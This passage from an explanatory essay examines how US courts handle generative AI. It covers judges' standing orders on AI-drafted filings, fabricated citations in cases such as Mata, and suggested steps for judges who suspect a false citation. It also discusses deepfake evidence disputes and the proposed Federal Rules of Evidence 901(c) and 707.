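The task force criticized judges' standing orders on generative AI in its Year 1 report. By August 2024, judges had issued dozens of these orders, with requirements that varied widely and were often vague. The task force accepted that judges had real concerns about client confidentiality and lawyers' ethics. But it feared that the orders would discourage lawyers and people without lawyers from using generative AI at all, and might hold back tools that could improve access to justice.

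Two members of the task force had made a fuller argument a year earlier. In a 2023 article in the journal *Judicature*, Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and the computer scientist Daniel Brown concluded that disclosure and certification were mostly unnecessary. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The three objected that some orders did not define AI clearly, that disclosure could expose a lawyer's private work on a case, and that lawyers would have to track a different rule for each judge. They preferred public notices about the risks or, if courts wanted binding requirements, court-wide rules adopted after public comment.

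Judge Goddard also objected to the orders, telling the ABA Journal that they "smell like fear" and can discourage people from trying the tools. She brought in experts to teach her colleagues. In one of her own experiments, she and her clerks gave ChatGPT and Claude a public complaint and a motion to dismiss from a case in which one side had no lawyer, and asked them to draft the opposition, to see how litigants might use the tools.

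Judges have better reasons for issuing these orders than this criticism suggests. Most of the people in Charlotin's American entries have no lawyer, and few of them will have read Rule 11. A plain warning that chatbots invent cases may be the only notice they get. Lawyers can also need the warning. Schwartz, who had practiced for about 30 years, testified that it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case, and an order like Starr's would have told him. A certificate also makes a lawyer who signs a filing, as LoDuca did, ask who checked the citations.

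The strongest argument for requiring certificates is that they make sanctions easier to impose. Castel had to find bad faith, and he did so largely because the lawyers spent two months defending the citations. Had they apologized in March, he might have found only careless research, which was not enough for a judge to impose sanctions on his own initiative. A lawyer who certifies a check that never happened, however, has made a false statement to the court on the day of filing. If a filer submits no certificate, the judge can strike the brief without inquiring into anyone's state of mind.

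*Mata* also shows the limits of certification. LoDuca had already signed under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases cited. A more specific promise might have worked better, but lawyers who don't read what they sign will treat certificates the same way. Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use is less useful than certification because it identifies the honest users, who are the most likely to have checked their citations. Disclosure will also soon apply to nearly every brief as AI spreads through ordinary research software.

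### What courts have chosen since

Courts have mostly responded with warnings about AI. In December 2025, a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray listed 522 entries suggesting cautious use, 224 requiring disclosure or verification, and 6 prohibiting AI. The patchwork of court policies that the task force complained of in 2024 has therefore grown, although bans remain rare.

Some courts have moved from individual orders to general rules. The Fifth Circuit proposed a certification rule for all its filers in late 2023 but dropped it the next year. Florida amended its court rules in 2026 to require filings to include verification that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited," as quoted by UNC Law Library. That wording avoids two of the objections in *Judicature* because it needs no definition of AI and does not require lawyers to disclose how they work. It also applies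 to invented cases whether a person or a machine made them up. In August 2026 a New York City Bar Association committee called for a national framework within the ABA's model conduct rules, as reported in Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

These counts don't show whether orders reduce fabricated citations. Both orders and recorded cases rose sharply in 2025, but more AI use would explain both. The decline in 2026 came after many courts had acted, but also after the tools had improved. A fair test would compare similar courts with and without an order. It would check a random sample of briefs in each, because an order may also make judges look harder and so find more fabricated citations.

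### When a judge suspects a false citation

Castel's handling of *Mata* and a 2026 case in Oregon's Supreme Court suggest a workable order of steps.

1. Look the case up by citation, name and docket number. A wrong page number may be a typing error. *Varghese* failed every check: its citation and its docket number belonged to two other cases. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for this, which Hicks (2026) describes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. If the case is real, read it for the quotation and the holding.

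2. Order the filer to account for the citations by a fixed date. Castel asked for copies, and got more fakes. The Oregon Supreme Court's *Witkins v McGreevy* (2026) order asked for more: the filers had to confirm each citation under penalty of perjury, explain how any errors got in, and give reasons why the court should not strike their petition. They acknowledged the fabrications the next day.

3. If the filer produces a doubtful opinion, ask the court that supposedly issued it. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that *Varghese* was not one of its rulings.

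4. Before imposing sanctions, issue an order to show cause that names each person at risk, the conduct in question and the legal basis for a penalty. (The Oregon court combined this with the second step.) Castel first named only LoDuca, then added Schwartz and the firm once he learned who had done the research.

5. Take written answers and, if the facts are still unclear, hold a hearing under oath. Judge each person's knowledge separately.

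6. Choose the least severe sanction that will deter a repeat, giving weight to candor and to whether the filer had a lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state judges were not imposing big fines on people who represented themselves.

7. Decide the motion on the real authorities that remain, and search the court's own draft for the false ones, which the trial judge in the Georgia divorce apparently did not do.

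## Deciding whether AI-made or disputed evidence is admitted

A judge can look up a doubtful citation, but has no authoritative copy of a phone call to compare with a disputed recording. The judge has to work from the file, its history and the people who vouch for it.

The judge's task also depends on whether the parties agree that AI made the item. Grossman and Grimm (2025) distinguish the two situations in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*. With acknowledged AI evidence, both sides accept that an AI system produced the item but argue about whether the result is any good. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* gives the example of a fraud trial in which the defense offers an AI-produced accounting report to show that the financial data do not fit the government's theory. With disputed evidence, which Grossman and Grimm call "unacknowledged," one side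 offers an item as a genuine record of events and the other calls it a fabrication.

### Testing a disputed recording under today's rules

Judges can do much without a new rule. Grossman and Grimm advise courts to plan early, which could mean setting a deadline for any claim that an exhibit is fake. Without a deadline, the party offering the exhibit may first hear the accusation just before trial, too late to hire an expert.

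The next step is discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The opponent needs the original file, or better still the device that made it, because a copy sent through a messaging app may have lost its metadata, the stored details of when and how the file was made. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts texts for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), gave its members an article by digital forensics expert Lars Daniel, who trusts examining the source device above any other method. A genuine text message leaves matching entries in the phone's message database and backups, so a screenshot of a threat with no such entries is probably a fabrication. The method can fail, because someone can photograph a fake image on a monitor and the phone will store it as a new photo. Phones also hold much private material, and Grossman and Grimm suggest protective orders to limit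 who sees it.

Experts can examine the file or device, but detection software gives them limited help. Daniel writes that it performs well on laboratory data and much worse on files that are compressed, reposted or made with a newer technique. Another article in Capra's memo warns that a tool may report an "86% likelihood" of fakery without accounting for the possibility that compression caused the oddities it detected. General chatbots did worse. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, removed the watermarks from 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora and showed them to three chatbots. Grok failed to identify them as AI-made 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Newer models may do better, but a chatbot's answer is a poor basis for excluding evidence.

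Provenance tools record where a file came from. The best-known standard, C2PA, attaches a cryptographically signed record of the device, the time and later edits. The task force's Year 1 report named it as an example of the tools courts need. Such a record helps, but most photos that parties offer as evidence don't have one, and a missing record does not show that a photo is fake.

One side may be unable to afford a forensic expert. In a civil case, Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets the judge appoint a neutral expert and divide the fee between the parties, but this helps only if at least one party can pay.

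The judge can then hold a hearing without the jury. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case about enforcing a settlement, a federal judge in Virginia did this after the defendant called an audio recording a deepfake. A witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it, and the judge found this enough under Rule 901. Capra objected that a good voice clone can fool people who know the speaker.

Even if the recording passes Rule 901, the judge can exclude it under Rule 403. A threat in a familiar voice may stay with jurors even after an expert explains why it is probably a clone, and the judge can count that danger against admission. But Rule 403 favors admission, so most recordings that pass Rule 901 will reach the jury.

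### A proven deepfake and a baseless accusation

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a 2025 housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs submitted two videos that supposedly showed a witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with another video of the same woman. In the submitted videos, the accent, gestures and pauses were different, the voice was monotone, and the mouth movements did not match the words. She found both were deepfakes and dismissed the case as a sanction. She also suspected other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether they were authentic. Capra thought the videos were among the worst deepfakes ever made, so the case is weak evidence that judges can detect more convincing ones.

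*DeMissie v. Ford*, a 2026 federal case in Nevada, had the opposite outcome. A man suing over an altercation with casino security claimed that someone had inserted words he never said into police body camera and casino footage. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. A police systems administrator swore that the department could not add material to its recordings, and a forensic analyst vouched for the casino's files. The judge watched the footage, found no sign of alteration and ruled that the plaintiff's "personal belief" did not prove tampering. By then, the other side had paid for an expert report. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist from the task force's first deepfake webinar, had warned in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) that false claims about body camera footage could be taken seriously where people distrust the police.

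A baseless claim can also reach the jury after the judge has rejected it. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa sexual abuse case, the defendant said a video of the abuse might be a deepfake but offered no evidence. The appeals court held in 2026 that "bare conjecture" was not enough to keep the video out. It also treated the deepfake question as one for the jury, and the defendant had been free to tell jurors, without any support, that the video was fake, which is an example of the liar's dividend. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports that defense attorneys have begun to use this "deepfake defense."

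Under the Year 1 report, a lawyer whose client has used generative AI to create deepfakes must question the authenticity of the evidence before offering it to a court or using it in settlement talks. The report also advises extra care with any evidence from clients. If a client brings in a screenshot of a threat, the lawyer can ask for the phone it came from.

The task force also said that lawyers should not exploit the liar's dividend. A lawyer whose client has privately admitted that a video is real therefore should not tell jurors it may be a deepfake, but a lawyer whose client denies making a recording can still request the original file. The report gives little guidance on how much evidence a lawyer who does not know whether a recording is genuine needs before claiming it is fake.

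### Two proposals for a Rule 901(c)

Grimm and Grossman proposed a new Rule 901(c) for disputed electronic evidence. In the version the task force summarized in 2024, the opponent must first persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not fabricated or altered. The proponent must then show that its probative value outweighs its likely prejudicial effect. This test is stricter than Rule 403, which favors admission when the two are equal.

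They made this proposal while calling the current rules "sufficiently adaptable" to handle deepfakes without a higher standard of proof. The two positions are compatible because the proposal does not change the proponent's burden under Rule 901. It adds a requirement for the opponent and, if the opponent meets it, a stricter balancing test. Still, a proponent who would win under Rule 403 could lose under the new test, so the change is more than procedural. Michael Chertoff, one of the task force's special advisors, wrote in the same report that the authentication rules would need adapting.

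By 2025, Grossman and Grimm had become more doubtful about disputed evidence. They thought courts could apply the existing rules to acknowledged AI evidence, either flexibly or with slight changes, but they described difficulties in using those rules to decide whether an item was a deepfake. They also lowered the threshold for the opponent, who, in the wording that NAPCO quotes, has to show only that a jury "reasonably could find" that AI altered or fabricated the item.

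The lower threshold fixes an oddity in the 2024 text, which has the judge weigh a recording's value as proof even after the opponent has convinced the judge that it is probably fake. But more genuine recordings would then face the stricter balance. Capra disliked both the proposed Rule 901(c) and the pair's separate amendment to Rule 901(b)(9), according to EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*.

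The Advisory Committee has drafted its own Rule 901(c) but has not adopted it. Under the draft, the opponent would first have to offer evidence sufficient to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the item. The proponent would then have to prove authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence. Capra argues that current law is too weak at this second stage because a proponent facing serious evidence of fakery still has to meet only the low standard. He also argues that an unsupported claim that something "might be a deepfake" should be a "nonevent."

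As Brinsa describes it, Capra's September 2026 version would also require reasonable notice before trial. Its explanatory note says that a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough to prove authenticity at the second stage. Capra has proposed adding a list of facts that could support the opponent's claim, including missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody, the lack of an original file and the proponent's known use of AI tools.

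### One voicemail under four tests

In the voicemail example, a woman says she recognizes her former husband's voice, and his expert says it is a clone. After hearing both, the judge might put the chance that the voicemail is genuine at 40%, or at 55%. These numbers are illustrative, since judges do not normally state their doubts as percentages. Assuming the voicemail is either genuine or fabricated, a 40% chance that it is genuine means a 60% chance that it is fake.

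| Test | 40% likely genuine | 55% likely genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 901 | Goes to the jury | Goes to the jury |
| Grimm-Grossman, 2024 | Excluded unless its probative value outweighs the prejudice | Goes to the jury |
| Grimm-Grossman, later wording | Excluded unless its probative value outweighs the prejudice | Excluded unless its probative value outweighs the prejudice |
| Advisory Committee's draft | Excluded | Goes to the jury |

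Even where the table shows the voicemail going to the jury, the judge could still exclude it under Rule 403. The judge's estimate of whether the voicemail is genuine does not decide the Rule 901 question under current law. Under the 2024 Grimm-Grossman text, the husband has shown that the voicemail is probably fake if the judge puts the chance that it is genuine at 40%, but not at 55%. Under their later wording, his expert's testimony is enough to trigger the stricter balance in both cases. That testimony also satisfies the first stage of the committee's draft, and the woman must then persuade the judge that the voicemail is more likely than not genuine.

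The 2024 text and the committee's draft differ most when the judge finds the voicemail equally likely to be real or fake, which may often happen with a good deepfake. Under the 2024 text, the husband has failed to prove that the voicemail is fake, so it goes to the jury. Under the committee's draft, the woman has failed to prove that it is authentic, so the judge excludes it.

The husband's expert also matters. If he had only a lawyer's assertion that voices are easy to clone, the committee's draft would leave the woman with her ordinary burden. His own sworn denial is harder to classify. It seems enough to support a finding, since a reasonable juror might believe him. But a denial is easy to make, and if it were enough, nearly anyone could force the other side to prove a recording genuine. Capra's proposed list includes independent evidence that contradicts the item, and a party's own denial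 is hardly independent.

### Whether courts need the rule

Few federal judges have seen a deepfake dispute. In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, along with judges of the Court of International Trade and the Court of Federal Claims. Brinsa reports that 931 (45%) replied. Fifteen of them, or 1.6%, said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of those judges had seen it happen once.

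The survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged, and it left out state courts, which hear most family cases. One judge who responded described a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a person was indicted based on it. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material, but the case shows that a fake can lead to an indictment without a court testing it.

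Some scholars think the existing rules are enough. Ed Cheng, a law professor whose essay Capra included in his memo, argues that as fakes become common, jurors will trust recordings less and rely more on the witness who presents them. Courts already deal with unreliable eyewitnesses through cross-examination, experts and occasional jury instructions. Capra replies that many jurors would be fooled before attitudes adjusted. His better point is that jurors would also trust genuine recordings less, so the woman's real voicemail would carry less weight because other people had forged theirs.

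Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued since 2020 that courts have the tools they need, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. *Amyda* supports her view on admissibility, since the Iowa court rejected an unsupported claim without a special rule. Other courts have disagreed with each other. The judge in *Burnley* accepted a familiar voice as enough, while New York's highest court was much stricter in *Matter of M.S.*, by a vote of 4 to 3. Judge Singas, dissenting, preferred the federal draft and feared that the majority would demand an expert whenever a litigant "cries 'deepfake.'" The disagreement among courts is a better argument for a rule than the number of cases so far.

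A rule that moves the decision from jurors to judges will not help much if judges cannot spot fakes either. In a paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier question the assumption that the people who decide authenticity can tell real media from synthetic media well enough. Judges are no better than jurors at detecting fakes by looking or listening, so any advantage would have to come from the file's history and expert evidence.

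### Acknowledged AI evidence and proposed Rule 707

For acknowledged AI evidence, Grimm and Grossman would replace "accurate" in Rule 901(b)(9) with "valid and reliable." The proponent would also have to describe the software and show that it produced valid and reliable results in the specific case. A process is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it does so consistently. A single accurate result does not prove that a process works. Grossman compares a process that is reliable but not valid to a shooter who hits the same wrong spot every time, and one that is valid but not reliable to a shooter who aims at the center but scatters shots all around it.

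The Advisory Committee took a different approach with proposed Rule 707. The rule would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702 if a person testified to it. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. In the fraud trial, the defense would have to show that the AI accounting report would help the jury, that it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system had applied those methods reliably to these accounts. Debevoise's *Federal Judicial Conference to Revise Rules of Evidence to Address AI Risks* (2025) lists the problems behind the proposal, including bias, analytical error and results that nobody can interpret.

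The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing the proposal after its meeting of May 2, 2025. The vote was 8 to 1, according to press reports. The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Critics called the draft overbroad or premature, or predicted side disputes over the rule itself, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

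The legal group WLF supported the goal of proposed Rule 707 but opposed its text. WLF argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. Lawyers could, for example, read a rule for machine evidence "without an expert witness" as permission not to call an expert, leaving the other side with no one to cross-examine. Extending the rule to evidence that experts present would remove that incentive, but Capra worried about a "confusing system" in which the judge tests the machine under Rule 707 and then the expert under Rule 702.

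*Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), a packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, includes testimony urging the committee to define standards for machines directly instead of borrowing Rule 702's vocabulary, which was written for human experts. This objection has some force because a judge can ask an accountant why she treated a payment as suspicious, but may need error rates and test results to answer the same question about a model. Nicole Owens, who heads the federal defender's office in Idaho, supported the proposed rule. In response to the fear that it would stifle technology, she said that it bans nothing and only extends to machines the principle that a court should check expert-like conclusions before jurors hear them.

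In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to move ahead with Rule 707. It revised the text and planned to study it further together with deepfakes, as it explained in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). The symposium that followed was to consider whether either rule was necessary and how to make it workable, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

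The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026, and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to verify content. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. If they are right, disputes under a new Rule 901(c) will depend mostly on records of where a file came from. Police departments and casinos have staff who can supply those records, as they did in *DeMissie*, but a tenant with a video forwarded by a neighbor usually has no one who can.

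The symposium did not settle the fate of Rule 901(c), which was still an unapproved draft when Brinsa wrote five days later.
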